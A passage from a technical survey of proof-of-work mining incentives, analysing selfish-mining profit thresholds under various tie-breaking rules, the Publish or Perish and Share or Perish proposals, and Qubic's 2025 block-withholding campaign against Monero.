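Part of the explanation is that their game handles ties differently. All publications in a period are simultaneous, so no branch arrives first, and a shared coin toss settles ties. The comparable threshold is therefore 23.21%, not the higher figures for a miner who loses ties. Their game also lets A keep any number of secret branches, return to any old block, and follow strategies that never return to a fresh start. A also sees the result of the shared toss before choosing which block to extend. In the version Sapirshtein and colleagues computed, miners toss separately, so half of the others' power works on each branch and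 A has no common result to see.

Mueller-Frank and colleagues cite the complete-information proof in *Blockchain Mining Games* as the one known case. Ferreira and Weinberg's result is stronger. Their proof-of-stake game allows every proof-of-work strategy and gives A additional options, and they also define the payoff by the limit inferior. If no strategy beats honest play in that game, no proof-of-work strategy does either. The ordinary longest-chain rule is therefore an equilibrium when ties go against the deviator and no miner has more than 30.8% of the hash power, even if miners can hide blocks and choose any parent.

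The remark still applies to ties settled by a shared coin. The computation makes it very likely that small miners have no profitable deviation there either, since one would require working on several branches at once or seeing the toss early, and neither looks worthwhile for a miner who rarely finds two blocks in a row. But that is a judgement about plausibility, whereas the proof for a lead threshold covers all the strategies in the game.

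### Approximate equilibrium

A weaker guarantee is often easier to prove. Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias (2022), in *Blockchain Nash Dynamics and the Pursuit of Compliance*, define an ε-Nash equilibrium as a set of strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. For honest mining, where miner i earns α_i, the condition is

u_i ≤ α_i + ε

for every miner i and every strategy it might use. With ε = 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. The guarantees for FruitChains and Colordag, two designs that change how miners are paid, are approximate.

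The ordinary longest-chain rule already satisfies a condition of this kind. A's share can never exceed α/(1 − α), however miners break ties, so its gain is at most

α/(1 − α) − α = α²/(1 − α).

This is about 0.01 percentage points for a miner with 1% of the power, 1.1 points for one with 10%, and 12.9 points for one with 30%. If no miner has more than 1%, honest mining is therefore an approximate equilibrium with ε of about 0.0001, even if the deviator wins every tie and the exact profit threshold is zero.

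How ε is measured matters for larger miners. A gain of one percentage point is worth 63 of the 6,300 new bitcoins that miners receive every two weeks. That gain adds about 3% to the income of a miner with 30% of the power but doubles the income of one with 1%. An ε that looks negligible could still earn a miner enough to justify writing new mining software.

A small ε also does not limit the damage a deviation does to others. For a miner with a third of the mining power that gets no help in ties, the best policy Sapirshtein and colleagues computed earns 33.7%, so in their model honest mining is an approximate equilibrium with ε of about 0.004. Yet the same miner can switch to selfish mining and break even exactly while orphaning 23.5% of all blocks. It might do so for reasons outside the model. Sapirshtein and colleagues point out that a miner who loses nothing by withholding blocks can hide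 a conflicting payment in them every time until a double spend succeeds.

Karakostas and colleagues propose a different relaxation, which they call compliance. They start with everyone honest, let participants switch one after another to best responses that gain them more than ε, and ask whether this ever leads to any of a specified list of infractions, such as abstaining or producing conflicting blocks. Compliance can show whether a particular penalty deters a particular infraction. But it allows any deviation not on the list, so a protocol can be compliant without being an equilibrium.

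## How should miners choose between equally long chains?

As long as miners switch to any longer branch, no tie-breaking rule can raise the profit threshold above one third, because overriding works even when A gets no help in ties (γ = 0). Most proposals have a threshold below one third, and some allow deviations that don't work under Bitcoin's own rule.

### First seen, or a coin for each miner

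Bitcoin's first-seen rule depends on the order in which blocks arrive, which differs between computers and isn't stored permanently. According to *Fix tiebreak when loading blocks from disk*, a proposed correction to Bitcoin's main software, a computer that restarts during a tie loses the record of which branch came first and instead picks the block with the lower memory address.

A well-connected miner can exploit the order in which blocks arrive, but the first-seen rule still protects against A when A finds its block only after a rival block has spread. Every honest miner is already working on the rival block by then, so none switches to A's.

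Eyal and Sirer's remedy was for each miner to break ties with its own coin toss. In *Prevent 'Selfish mining' vulnerability (Eyal & Sirer 2013)*, posted in November 2013, nu11gravity asked Bitcoin's developers to adopt the change and guessed that it would take less than five minutes. Gregory Maxwell, one of the developers, replied within the hour that coin tosses would give miners a reason to delay blocks, even miners with no information advantage, and that the largest miners would earn too much as a result. Bitcoin kept its existing tie-breaking rule. Ethereum broke ties at random while it ran on proof of work.

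Maxwell's worry was justified. Under random tie-breaking, half the other miners mine on a badly connected miner's block in a tie, whereas under first-seen none of them would. This lowers that miner's threshold from about a third to 23.21%, as Sapirshtein and colleagues computed. The threshold under first-seen with γ = 1/2 is higher, at 25%, because random tie-breaking lets a block win a tie even if it arrives late.

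Suppose A has 25% of the power, and its branch has one block while the public branch has two, perhaps because A has just lost a tie. We score A by the fee method, with the fee set at 0.25 so that honest mining breaks even. If A gives up now, two of the others' blocks join the chain and A loses 0.5 points. Alternatively, A could mine on for one more block. With probability 0.75 the others find it, and A gives up with a loss of 0.75 points. With probability 0.25 A finds it and publishes, and the branches tie at two blocks each.

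Under first-seen, that late tie is worth nothing on average, because nobody joins A's branch and A has a 25% chance of getting three blocks (2.25 points) and a 75% chance of losing 0.75 points. A therefore loses an average of 0.5625 points by mining on, which is more than it loses by giving up, so it should give up. Under private coins, half of the other miners move to A's branch, and the tie is worth 0.75 points. Mining on then loses A only 0.375 points, less than giving up. Sapirshtein and colleagues computed the same policy for a miner with 25%, who carries on with one block against two, publishes on reaching two against two, and gives up at one against three.

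### Preferring the newest block

A withheld block is old by the time its owner publishes it. If miners could tell a block's age, they could choose the newest block in a tie and leave the withholding miner with almost no support. Such rules are called last-generated rules.

Heilman (2014), in *One Weird Trick to Stop Selfish Miners*, proposed the earliest of them. Miners cannot trust the time written in a block, because A would write a later one. Heilman instead uses unforgeable timestamps from a random beacon, a public service that issues a fresh random number at fixed intervals. A block that contains the latest number must have been created after the beacon issued that number. If a new number comes every 60 seconds and blocks take ten minutes on average, a rival block has about a 7% chance of appearing before A's secret block goes out of date. That keeps γ close to zero, and Heilman puts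 the threshold at 32%, compared with 25% for coin tosses.

But the calculation covers only selfish mining, and a preference for new blocks can make a different deviation profitable. In the simplest version, the newest of the tied blocks wins however late it arrives. When another miner publishes a block, A can ignore it and keep mining on that block's parent. If A finds the next block, that block is newer, so everyone moves to it and the other miner's block is orphaned. If the others find the next block, A gives up. With the fee set at α, A loses α points by accepting the first block and an average of α(1 − α) by carrying on, which is less for a miner of any size. A miner with 10% of the mining power who always does this ends up with 10.5% of the chain.

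Biçer and Küpçü (2020) reached the same conclusion about Heilman's rule. They describe two attacks that are profitable for a miner of any size, one of which works even if an authority issues the timestamps. Their own rule, Fortis, works with forgeable timestamps and protects honest miners against the known attacks of this type when the attacker has less than 27.0% of the mining power.

Last-generated rules therefore need an acceptance window, a short period after the first block during which miners still consider a rival. They also need a clock that A cannot set. Sakurai and Shudo (2024), in *Tie-Breaking Rule Based on Partial Proof of Work in a Blockchain*, build one out of mining itself:

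1. Miners publish near misses as well as blocks. A near miss is a block header whose hash is too high for a valid block but below a limit n times as high as the block target. With n = 50, miners find about 50 of them in the time it takes to find one block.
2. Each miner puts a fingerprint of the near misses it knows into the block it is working on. It counts only those that arrived at least 2Δ_B + Δ_P ago, where Δ_B and Δ_P are upper limits on the time that blocks and near misses take to reach everyone.
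3. In a tie, miners consider the blocks that arrived within Δ_B of the earliest one and choose the block with the most near misses. A block ranks last if any of its near misses reached them less than 2Δ_B ago.

Once A has found a block, the number of near misses in it is fixed, while the other miners' unfinished blocks keep collecting more. The last condition prevents A from padding its block with near misses that it kept secret. If T is the average time between blocks, Sakurai and Shudo show that

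γ ≤ 1 − (n − 1)/(n + α/(1 − α)) · exp(−(2Δ_B + 2Δ_P)/T).

The fraction is the chance that an honest miner finds a near miss before anyone finds the next block. The exponential is the chance that every honest miner then has time to include that near miss in their work.

A near miss takes up 80 bytes, so with n = 50 the rule adds only about four kilobytes of traffic every ten minutes. Miners can adopt it one by one because it doesn't change which blocks are valid, but they have to share a new kind of message.

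Sakurai and Shudo (2024), in *A Fully Local Last-Generated Rule in a Blockchain*, remove that requirement. Each miner compares the time written in a block with its own clock when the block arrives. If no two miners' clocks differ by more than Δ_O, an honest block can seem to come from at most Δ_O in the future, and can seem at most Δ_O + Δ_B old. In a tie, miners drop any block outside these limits and toss a coin among the rest. A's best reply is to date its block ahead, so that the block looks fresh for longer. That works for at most 2Δ_O + 3Δ_B after A finds it, which gives

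γ ≤ 1/2 − 1/2 · exp(−(2Δ_O + 3Δ_B)/T).

Accurate clocks make this rule very effective, but nobody knows how accurate Bitcoin miners' clocks are. Sakurai and Shudo infer from the small number of forks in Ethereum that most clocks there agree to within a few seconds. For Bitcoin, they recommend the cautious setting of 200 seconds.

| Rule | Assumed limits | Upper bound on γ | Threshold for selfish mining | Threshold if A also tries late ties |
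|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses, n = 50 | Δ_B = Δ_P = 10 s | 10.1% | 32.2% | 32.0% |
| Near misses, n = 50 | Δ_B = Δ_P = 20 s | 15.9% | 31.5% | 31.1% |
| Clock check | Δ_O = 20 s, Δ_B = 20 s | 7.7% | 32.4% | – |
| Clock check | Δ_O = 200 s, Δ_B = 20 s | 26.8% | 29.7% | – |

The near-miss rule's bounds on γ apply to an attacker with half of all mining power. The thresholds for the clock check come from putting its bound on γ into Eyal and Sirer's formula. In simulated ties, the near-miss rule kept γ below its bound, at 3.3% and 7%.

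The figures in the last column depend on a short acceptance window. When Sakurai and Shudo let A keep trying for seven minutes after each honest block, the threshold fell to 27.5%. Their extended strategy adds only one tactic to selfish mining, so these thresholds don't cover every deviation.

### Rules that read the answer off the blocks

Miners don't need clocks or coin flips to break a tie if they can choose a winner using only the tied blocks themselves. They then all choose the same block, regardless of network speed. The obvious rule is to choose the block with the lowest hash, which someone suggested on Bitcoin's developer mailing list within days of Eyal and Sirer's paper.

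Harris (2013), in *Possible Solution To SM Attack*, pointed out the flaw the same day. A miner who finds a block can see its hash and easily work out the chance that somebody else will find a lower one. If the hash is unusually low, the miner knows that the block will probably win a tie.

The size of this advantage is easy to calculate. Valid hashes are spread evenly between zero and the target. If A's hash lies at a fraction x of the target, a rival block beats it with probability x. With the fee again at α, publishing immediately earns A 1 − α points. Suppose A instead hides the block, and publishes two blocks together if it finds the next one as well. If the others find a block first, A publishes and hopes to win the tie. If it loses, it mines on for one more block, which breaks even on average. Hiding the block then earns

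2α(1 − α) + (1 − α)²(1 − x),

which is more than 1 − α whenever

x < α/(1 − α).

A miner with 10% of the mining power should therefore hide any block whose hash is in the lowest 11% of the valid range, and a miner with 1% should hide any block whose hash is in the lowest 1%. Every miner eventually finds such a block, so the profit threshold is zero.

But small miners gain so little from this plan that few would bother to deviate. A miner with 10% of the mining power gets about 10.05% of the chain, and a miner with 1% gets about 1.00005%.

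Published analyses support this. Doger and Ulukus (2025), in *Voting-Based Semi-Parallel Proof-of-Work Protocol*, examined Bobtail, a design in which each block combines many small proofs of work and the miner whose proof has the lowest hash assembles it. Drawing on Zhang and Preneel's earlier work on lowest-hash rules, they argue that Bobtail's profit threshold is zero, and they support this with a simulation. In their graph, the gain for small miners is barely visible, but an attacker with at least a third of the mining power earns more than α/(1 − α), the most that any deviation can earn under the ordinary longest-chain rule. Bobtail also differs from that rule in other ways, so not all of this gain comes from predictable hashes.

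Harris suggested comparing the hashes from their last bit instead, with a 1 beating a 0. But a miner can read the last bits of its own hash as easily as the first, and a hash ending in a long run of ones will almost always win. In Harris's later, better scheme, the higher hash wins if the two are close together, and the lower one wins otherwise. With the right definition of "close", every hash has an even chance against an unknown rival, and all miners still pick the same block.

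Developers of Bitcoin Cash, which split off from Bitcoin, arrived at a simpler version in a discussion. *A Deterministic Tiebreaker for Bitcoin Block Selection* proposes joining the hashes of the tied blocks A and B, hashing the result, and choosing A if the output falls in the lower half of the range and B otherwise. The proposal mainly aimed to spread accidental losses evenly between well-connected and badly connected miners. When a participant asked why the block with the lower hash shouldn't simply win, the answer was that a miner who found a block with a lucky hash would withhold it, whereas with the joint hash nobody can know whether a block would win a tie until its rival exists.

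Another participant objected that a miner could ignore a newly published block and keep working on its parent. If the miner found a competing block this way, no one else would switch to it under the first-seen rule, but under the joint hash there is an even chance that everyone would. Someone replied that the miner would also halve its chance of getting paid.

Both are partly right, and the fee determines which effect is larger. If A accepts the new block, it loses α points. If A mines on for one block and tries the tie if it finds one, it loses 1.5α(1 − α) points, which is less only if α is above one third. A miner with 10% of the power would lose 0.135 points instead of 0.1. This particular plan therefore leaves any miner with less than a third of the power worse off.

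Settling ties by an unpredictable joint hash amounts to tossing a fair coin, and under that rule a miner with more than 25% of the mining power profits from selfish mining, in which it withholds its own blocks. In a related thread, *CHIP-2025-03 Faster Blocks for Bitcoin Cash*, a participant doubted that withholding could be profitable, since the miner risks losing an otherwise safe block on a coin toss. This objection holds for small miners. Late ties are also possible.

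Zhang and Preneel tested all of these options with the same kind of computation that Sapirshtein and colleagues used. In their slides for *Lay Down the Common Metrics*, they rate private coins, the lowest hash and unpredictable deterministic rules worse than Bitcoin's first-seen rule at preventing a minority attacker from altering the chain. They list Ethereum among the systems that used private coins, Rootstock for the lowest hash, and Byzcoin and Omniledger for unpredictable deterministic rules.

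### One coin for everybody

A shared coin is a random value that every miner sees and nobody can predict or influence. On average, it gives A the same chance in a one-block tie as private coins do. If A has 30% of the power, private coins split the other 70% evenly between the branches, so A's branch gets the next block with probability 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65. With a shared coin, all the other miners join A's branch half of the time, and it is then certain to get the next block. The other half of the time, they all join the rival branch, and A's branch gets the next block with probability 0.3. The average is again 0.65, so the threshold for selfish mining is 25% under either kind of coin.

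Private coins split the honest miners between branches, so they compete with each other instead of with A, while a shared coin puts all honest power on one branch. *Model Checking Bitcoin and other Proof-of-Work Consensus Protocols* (2020) reports that private coins reduced the number of honest blocks a selfish miner displaced but made long forks more likely.

A public coin matters most under a lead threshold. If private coins split the honest miners in half and each half stayed on its branch until the other was I blocks longer, the lead would drift up and down at random, and settling the fork would take I² blocks on average. With I = 10, that is 100 blocks, or about 17 hours, and A could prolong the fork by helping whichever branch was behind. Mueller-Frank and colleagues therefore have all miners use one public coin in their inertial mining rule. Their proof also relies on this coin, because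 it treats all the honest miners as a single player who works on one block at a time. Late ties don't work under this rule, because miners who have already moved on to a block stay with it.

The timing of the coin is as important as its fairness. Suppose A already knows, when it finds a block, how the next tie will go. If A would lose, it publishes at once, like an honest miner. If it would win, it hides the block at no risk at all. Either A finds the next block too and publishes both, or somebody else finds one and A's block displaces it. A never loses a block, so this pays for a miner of any size. If half of the tosses go A's way, its share is

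(α + α²/2)/(1 + α²/2),

which is 10.45% for a miner with 10% of the power. That is about nine times the gain from lucky hashes under the lowest-hash rule.

Learning the result only after a rival block appears helps A much less. Under the Bitcoin Cash proposal, A can compute the joint hash at that point, before deciding whether to publish. According to *A Deterministic Tiebreaker for Bitcoin Block Selection*, A would then release a winning block immediately, but with a losing one it would try to find another block on top. A would do the same if the tie were decided after publication, because it loses nothing by showing a losing block. A took the main risk earlier, when it hid the block without knowing the result.

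Seeing the coin flip early does help A if it has several secret blocks, since it can publish the one that wins. Mueller-Frank and colleagues let A keep any number of secret branches, so they need the stricter condition that a miner publishing in one period does not yet know the coin flip that will settle ties in the next. Every tied block then has an equal chance of winning, given everything A knows.

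### Where the coin could come from

The model assumes the coin exists, but a real network would have to produce one within seconds of a tie, and block hashes are a poor source. The hashes of older blocks are random but already public, so A could predict the toss. A can't predict both tied blocks' hashes when it hides its block, but it knows them by the time it publishes. The next block's hash comes too late for an ordinary tie, because that block makes one branch longer.

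Under a lead threshold, a fork can outlast the next block, so that block's hash could decide the toss. But the miner who finds that block would see the result first and could discard the block if the result was unfavourable. If A discards every unfavourable block it finds, it wins the toss with probability 1/(2 − α) instead of 1/2, which is 58.8% if A has 30% of the mining power. A's influence is limited because other miners usually find the deciding block.

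The cost of discarding a block depends on the block's position. If A would have been paid for it in any case, A gives up a full block reward. Suppose the toss settles a fork with k of A's blocks on one branch and k of the others' on the other. Winning rather than losing is worth k points to A (with the fee at α), so a second toss is worth k/2, while the discarded block would have earned 1 − α. Discarding pays if k > 2(1 − α), so a minority miner would do it whenever k is at least 2, but not when k = 1. If A mined the deciding block on its own branch, discarding it after an unfavourable toss costs nothing, because the toss would have orphaned the block together with that branch.

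Discarding unfavourable values is a more practical way to manipulate a lottery when each value takes little work to produce. Ferreira, Hahn and colleagues (2022) study the proof-of-stake lottery used by systems such as Algorand. In each round, every account signs a random seed and hashes the signature to get a credential. The account with the lowest-scoring credential leads the round, and that credential becomes the next seed. A user with several low-scoring accounts can choose which credentials to broadcast and so steer the next seed in their favour. Credentials take almost no work to produce, whereas a proof-of-work miner must find a whole block for each extra try.

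Mueller-Frank and colleagues suggest in a footnote that miners could draw the coin from the chain by applying standard secret sharing to the block labels, the random numbers that identify blocks in their model. Secret sharing splits a value into pieces so that a set number of holders can reconstruct it together but a smaller group learns nothing. If the miners of recent blocks held the pieces and revealed them only after a tie appeared, no minority miner could read the coin early or block it by refusing to take part.

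The footnote does not give a construction. Miners would need to exchange extra messages within seconds of a tie, and somebody would have to decide who holds the pieces and how many are enough. A miner with 45% of the power would hold about 45% of the pieces, so the threshold would have to be above that but low enough for the other miners to meet even when some of them are offline. Mueller-Frank and colleagues say that miners can adopt inertial mining without changing Bitcoin's architecture. That is clearly true of the lead threshold, but a coin made this way would at least require a new communication protocol.

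Miners might settle for an imperfect common coin. The protocol in *tortoise and hares* includes a weak common coin based on proof of work, a coin toss whose result honest participants will probably agree on. If they disagree, honest mining power splits between the branches, as it does with private coins.

An external beacon, like the one in Heilman's proposal, avoids most of these technical problems. Miners facing a tie would wait for the beacon's next number and use it to choose a chain. With a new number every 60 seconds, they would wait 30 seconds on average, and in about 5% of ties somebody would find another block first. However, Sakurai and Shudo object that a system built to do without trusted parties would depend on one, and that the beacon's operator could favour an attacker. In tie-breaking, the operator could do this without falsifying anything, by giving the attacker the numbers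 early. A miner that received them ten minutes early would be in the same position as the miner who earns 10.45% with 10% of the power.

Miners could do without an operator by using a verifiable delay function, which takes a set time to compute however many computers work on it in parallel, but whose result anyone can check quickly. The input could be the joint hash of the tied blocks. A cannot start the calculation until the rival block exists, and if the acceptance window closes before the calculation ends, A has to publish without knowing the result. The input must include the rival block because A could otherwise finish the calculation while withholding its own block.

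The delay has to be longer than the acceptance window even for an attacker with the fastest available hardware. With a window of 20 seconds and an attacker who computes three times as fast as everyone else, ordinary miners would need more than a minute to compute the result. In roughly one tie in ten, another block would arrive before they finished.

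## Can miners discount blocks that were published late?

No tie-breaking rule can stop A from overriding a public branch with a longer secret one. Zhang and Preneel designed *Publish Or Perish* to make that harder. Miners count only the blocks that arrived on time, so they can choose a shorter branch over a longer one.

In August 2025, a mining pool called Qubic began withholding blocks on Monero, a currency built for private payments. A Monero contributor known as tevador then proposed adopting the rule in *Selfish mining mitigations (Publish or Perish)*, and a month later proposed a stricter successor.

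### How the rule weighs a branch

A block's height is its position in the chain, counted from the genesis block. When a miner sees a fork, it compares the branches from the point where they separate:

1. A block is late if it arrives more than D seconds after another block of the same height. D should be longer than an honest block needs to reach everyone.
2. Whoever mines the next block includes in it the header of any timely rival to its parent. Such a rival is called an uncle.
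3. A branch's weight is the number of its timely blocks plus the number of uncles in those blocks.
4. If one branch is at least k blocks longer than the other, miners extend it regardless of weight. Otherwise they extend the heavier branch, and they choose at random if the weights are equal.

The miners' clocks need not agree, because each miner only measures the time between two arrivals on its own clock.

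Because of uncles, A can't gain weight relative to the other branch by publishing a secret block at the last moment. If the block is on time, it counts for A's branch, but the next block on the other branch includes it as an uncle, so it counts for that branch too. If the block is late, it counts for neither branch.

The rule falls back to plain length because miners can disagree about which blocks were late. After a network outage, miners on each side receive the other side's blocks late and consider their own branch heavier. A miner who was offline has no arrival times at all. All miners agree on length, so a lead of k blocks lets them reunite. The fallback also gives A a way around the rule, because miners who accept a long branch after an outage will also accept one that somebody withheld. Zhang (2019), in *Public Defense*, slides for a doctoral defence, traces selfish mining to Bitcoin's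 high tolerance for network splits.

### A secret two-block lead

Suppose k is three and A has two secret blocks, A1 and A2, when the others publish a block H1 at the same height as A1. Under the ordinary rule, A can publish both blocks at any time before the others find another one and win by two blocks to one. Under Publish or Perish, the result depends on how quickly A publishes.

| A's choice | Ordinary rule | A's weight | Others' weight | Publish or Perish |
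|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish both within D seconds of H1 | A wins | 2 | 1 | A wins |
| Publish both more than D seconds after H1, but before H2 | A wins | 1 | 1 | Coin toss |
| Publish A1 on time, then A2 when the others extend H1 with H2 | Tie | 2 | 3 | Others win |
| Publish both when the others find H2 | Tie | 1 | 2 | Others win |

In the third row, the others' extra point comes from A1, which H2 includes as an uncle. A2 cannot include H1 as an uncle because A found A2 before H1 existed. In the fourth row, A1 is late and does not count.

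A two-block lead therefore still displaces a block if A uses it immediately, but A can no longer hold a long lead and displace block after block. Suppose A has three secret blocks, publishes A1 on time after H1, and publishes the other two when H2 appears. A's branch has three blocks and the other has two, but both branches weigh three, so A has a 50% chance of winning instead of a certain win.

This matters far more for large miners than for small ones. Under the ordinary rule, once A is two blocks ahead, selfish mining displaces an average of (1 − α)/(1 − 2α) blocks before A's lead runs out. That is 1.75 blocks for a miner with 30% of the mining power and 13 for one with 48%. If A instead publishes everything as soon as the others find their first block, A displaces only one block, whatever its share of the mining power.

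That simple plan can still be profitable. Suppose A hides a block, waits until the others find one, and then publishes everything it has. If A has only one secret block at that point, the weights are equal and a coin toss decides which branch each miner extends. Messages are instant, as in the basic mining game. Starting from A's first hidden block, A loses an average of

(1 − α)²/2

blocks per episode, and the others lose an average of

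(1 − α)(1 + α)/2 + α.

The term before the plus sign comes from ties that A's branch wins. The α after it is the probability that A gets two blocks ahead, in which case it displaces exactly one block. As before, A profits if the others lose more than (1 − α)/α blocks for each block it loses. This simplifies to

α² − 4α + 1 < 0,

which holds for any minority miner with more than 2 − √3, or 26.8%, of the power. Under Publish or Perish with random ties, honest mining is therefore not an equilibrium if some miner is larger than that.

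| Other miners' behaviour in a tie | Selfish mining under the ordinary rule pays above | The simple plan under Publish or Perish pays above |
|---|---|---|
| Half of their power joins A's branch | 25% | 26.8% |
| None of it joins A's branch | 33.3% | 38.2% |

The last column gives only upper limits on the true profit thresholds, since a cleverer strategy may be profitable at a lower share. Even so, the rule's random tie-breaking cancels much of the benefit of discounting late blocks. Sapirshtein and colleagues computed that a miner with 30% of the power who always loses propagation races has no profitable strategy under Bitcoin's first-seen rule. Under Publish or Perish, the simple plan would give that miner 31.2% of the chain.

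### What the computation covers

Zhang and Preneel looked for A's best strategy by solving a Markov decision process, as Sapirshtein and colleagues had done for the ordinary rule. Their states need six entries instead of three because lengths alone no longer determine who is winning. tevador quotes the paper's result for a miner with 48% of the power, which gets about 64% of the rewards under Publish or Perish with k = 3, compared with about 88% without it. The rule therefore removes most of the advantage of a long secret lead, cutting the miner's excess over its fair share from 40 percentage points to 16. The simple plan alone earns the miner 58%, so the computed strategy adds about six points.

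These figures are lower bounds. According to the notes with the code for *Publish Or Perish*, the program can only follow races up to about 14 blocks long, but its output is accurate for miners with up to 47% of the power because longer races are extremely rare under the rule. The quoted 48% case is just outside that range.

The model also omits an attack on the deadline. If A publishes a block almost exactly D seconds after the rival block, some miners will receive it on time and others late. They will then assign different weights to the same branch and may work against each other. Zhang and Preneel believed that a minority miner could not do this successfully, but left the analysis to future work.

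Zhang's later slides rate the rule's protection against displaced blocks as "it depends" compared with Bitcoin's rule. Zhang concludes that no protocol in the study beats Bitcoin's in every respect, and warns that "Simulating one attack is not a security proof". Publish or Perish reduces what a large miner can gain, but it comes with no proof that honest mining is an equilibrium for miners of any particular size.

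### Qubic's campaign against Monero

Qubic is a separate blockchain project whose pool mined Monero. In August 2025 it announced a "51% takeover" of the currency and described its activity as selfish mining. The claim was hard to check because Monero blocks do not identify their miners and outsiders cannot see withheld blocks.

Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, reconstructed the campaign using blocks, including orphans, from their own Monero node and from public ones. Every few seconds, they recorded which block Qubic's pool was telling its members to extend. Monero community members supplied more blocks that they had captured from Qubic's network traffic. Lee and Kim identified Qubic's blocks by a distinctive pattern in a field that pools can fill freely, and checked this against keys that Qubic released after each week of mining.

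They then looked for bursts of at least two orphans an hour lasting at least four hours, and joined bursts separated by no more than six hours. This produced ten attack periods, totalling 430 hours. Qubic's share of all blocks found, including orphans, averaged 28.3% in these periods and 23.4% over the whole campaign. It was 38% in the shortest period and between 24% and 35% in the other nine. Qubic's share briefly exceeded 50% in some six-hour windows but never reached 51% over a day or a week.

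In a tie, other miners rarely extended Qubic's branch, so Lee and Kim put γ close to zero. Qubic's blocks tended to reach other nodes after the competing blocks, even when their timestamps were earlier. Qubic could still win a tie by finding the next block itself. In eight of the ten periods, the share of ties it won was larger than its share of the mining power, for example 49% against 35% in the first. Selfish mining with 28.3% of the mining power and no help in ties should lose money, as Qubic's did.

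| Ten attack periods combined | Qubic's share of the main chain |
|---|---|
| Honest mining | 28.3% |
| Prediction for selfish mining | 24.6% |
| Prediction for a cautious variant | 23.7% |
| Observed | 25.8% |

In the cautious variant, a miner with a lead of three publishes all three secret blocks when the others reduce that lead, instead of keeping some hidden. Lee and Kim included it because Qubic seemed to release its blocks earlier as the campaign went on. Neither model fits every period, and in two of the shorter ones Qubic did better than it would have by mining honestly. Overall, however, Qubic collected fewer blocks than its mining power should have earned, and this held for all 80 combinations of cut-offs that Lee and Kim tried when defining an attack.

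The campaign may have been profitable overall even if the attacks themselves lost money, because withholding blocks also makes the puzzles easier later. Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty about every two weeks, whereas Monero adjusts it continually, using a moving window of recent blocks. An attacker can therefore withhold for a while, return to honest mining once the puzzles are easier, and repeat the cycle. Lee and Kim argue that such intermittent attacks can be profitable even for a miner whose average power is below the usual profit threshold.

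To measure the effect, they calculated what the difficulty would have been if the chain had kept its normal pace during the attacks. Qubic found 7,806 accepted blocks in the intervals after the attacks, and would have found about 7,344 at that difficulty. The lower difficulty therefore gained it about 462 blocks, slightly more than the 411 it lost during the attacks.

Lee and Kim nevertheless conclude that Qubic ended up 460 blocks, or 4.0%, below honest mining. They compare its rewards with its share of a chain that always grows at the target speed, but between attacks the chain would have grown about 6% more slowly at the recalculated difficulty. Measured against its share of this slower chain, Qubic comes out about 50 blocks ahead, so at best it roughly broke even. Both baselines rest on assumptions about how much mining power everyone would otherwise have used, so the campaign does not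 rule out profitable intermittent attacks.

Mining income may not have been Qubic's main aim, since it used the campaign for publicity and tied its own token to the rewards. It may also have hoped for a lasting effect on prices, but between 1 August and 17 October Monero's price fell by 1.0% and the price of Qubic's token fell by 43.2%.

These sums understate the harm to Monero's users. Abandoned branches were almost always one block long outside the attack periods, but were often longer during them. On 14 September 2025, Qubic replaced 18 blocks at once and invalidated 115 transactions. This reorganisation went well past the ten blocks that Monero makes recipients wait before they can spend what they receive.

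Some of Monero's supporters tried to counter the withholding by capturing messages on Qubic's internal network, rebuilding its secret blocks, and sending them to Monero nodes before Qubic wanted to release them. Qubic responded by encrypting the messages and later by leaving transactions out of the block templates it shared, so that outsiders could no longer rebuild a block in time. Lee and Kim could not determine whether the early releases affected Qubic's income.

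### Publish or Perish for Monero

When Qubic had about a third of Monero's mining power, tevador rejected better tie-breaking as a defence because a miner of that size can often get ahead without a tie. The proposal instead uses Publish or Perish with k = 3 and a five-second limit for late blocks. Monero's miners find a block about every two minutes, so an honest block would rarely miss the limit.

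Each block would include the header of at most one uncle, about 80 bytes, in the transaction that pays the miner. Uncles would earn nothing. The block validity rules would stay the same, so the change would take effect once miners with most of the honest mining power adopted it. A second version would also split each block's reward with the miners of its uncles, and would require everyone to upgrade.

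The proposal also replaces the random choice between equally heavy branches with a fixed rule based on hashes. That rule would have to use the hashes of both blocks together, as in the Bitcoin Cash proposal, so that no miner can predict the result.

Either kind of tie-breaking would have helped Qubic. Under Monero's existing rule, other miners rarely extended Qubic's branch in a tie, because its blocks arrived second. Under the proposal, a block that arrived second but within five seconds would attract half of their power on average. If Qubic had 28.3% of the power and simply published all its withheld blocks when the others found their first block, it would then earn 28.9% of the rewards, a small profit where ordinary selfish mining made a loss. Keeping the first-seen rule for equal weights would avoid this, but it would again reward well-connected miners.

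Deep reorganisations are another weakness. In a follow-up, *Share or Perish (selfish mining mitigation)*, tevador acknowledges that Publish or Perish with k = 3 could not prevent reorganisations as deep as those Monero had just suffered. An attacker only has to get three blocks ahead at some point, however long the fork has lasted. If a miner with a third of the power never gives up, its chance of getting three blocks ahead from an even start is (1/2)³, or 12.5%. Under the ordinary rule it only has to get one block ahead, which it has a 50% chance of doing.

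Raising k to ten would cut the chance to about 0.1%. But miners who disagreed about which blocks were late would then stay on separate branches until one branch was ten blocks longer. tevador warns that even with k = 3, recovery from a network split could take more than 20 blocks, or over 40 minutes on Monero.

### Share or Perish

tevador's successor proposal measures a branch in smaller units. Besides full blocks, miners publish workshares, which are block headers that meet only one sixteenth of the difficulty. They resemble the near misses in Sakurai and Shudo's tie-breaking rule. A miner includes the workshares for its current parent in its block, about 15 of them on average. The block's header and each workshare count for one sixteenth of a normal block.

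The recommended settings are w = 16 (the ratio between the difficulty of a block and of a workshare), d = 5 seconds and k = 3. Two deadlines apply:

- A block has no weight if it arrives more than five seconds after the main chain's block of the same height.
- A workshare has no weight unless miners saw it more than five seconds before the block that contains it.

Together they leave a withholding miner with no good time to publish its workshares. If A keeps its workshares secret until it publishes the block, they don't count. If it publishes the workshares first and waits long enough for them to count, the block is late. The workshares in a block must also carry consecutive numbers, so a workshare that A hides is likely to clash with a public one.

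In the two-block lead that still succeeds under Publish or Perish, A hides A1, finds A2, and publishes both as soon as the others find H1. A1 keeps the weight of the workshares that were already public when A found it. The workshares in A2 have no weight because they name A1 as their parent, so A could not publish them without revealing A1. A2 therefore adds only one sixteenth of a block. Meanwhile, the others have kept collecting workshares for H1, usually more than 15, so H1 nearly always outweighs A1 and A2 together.

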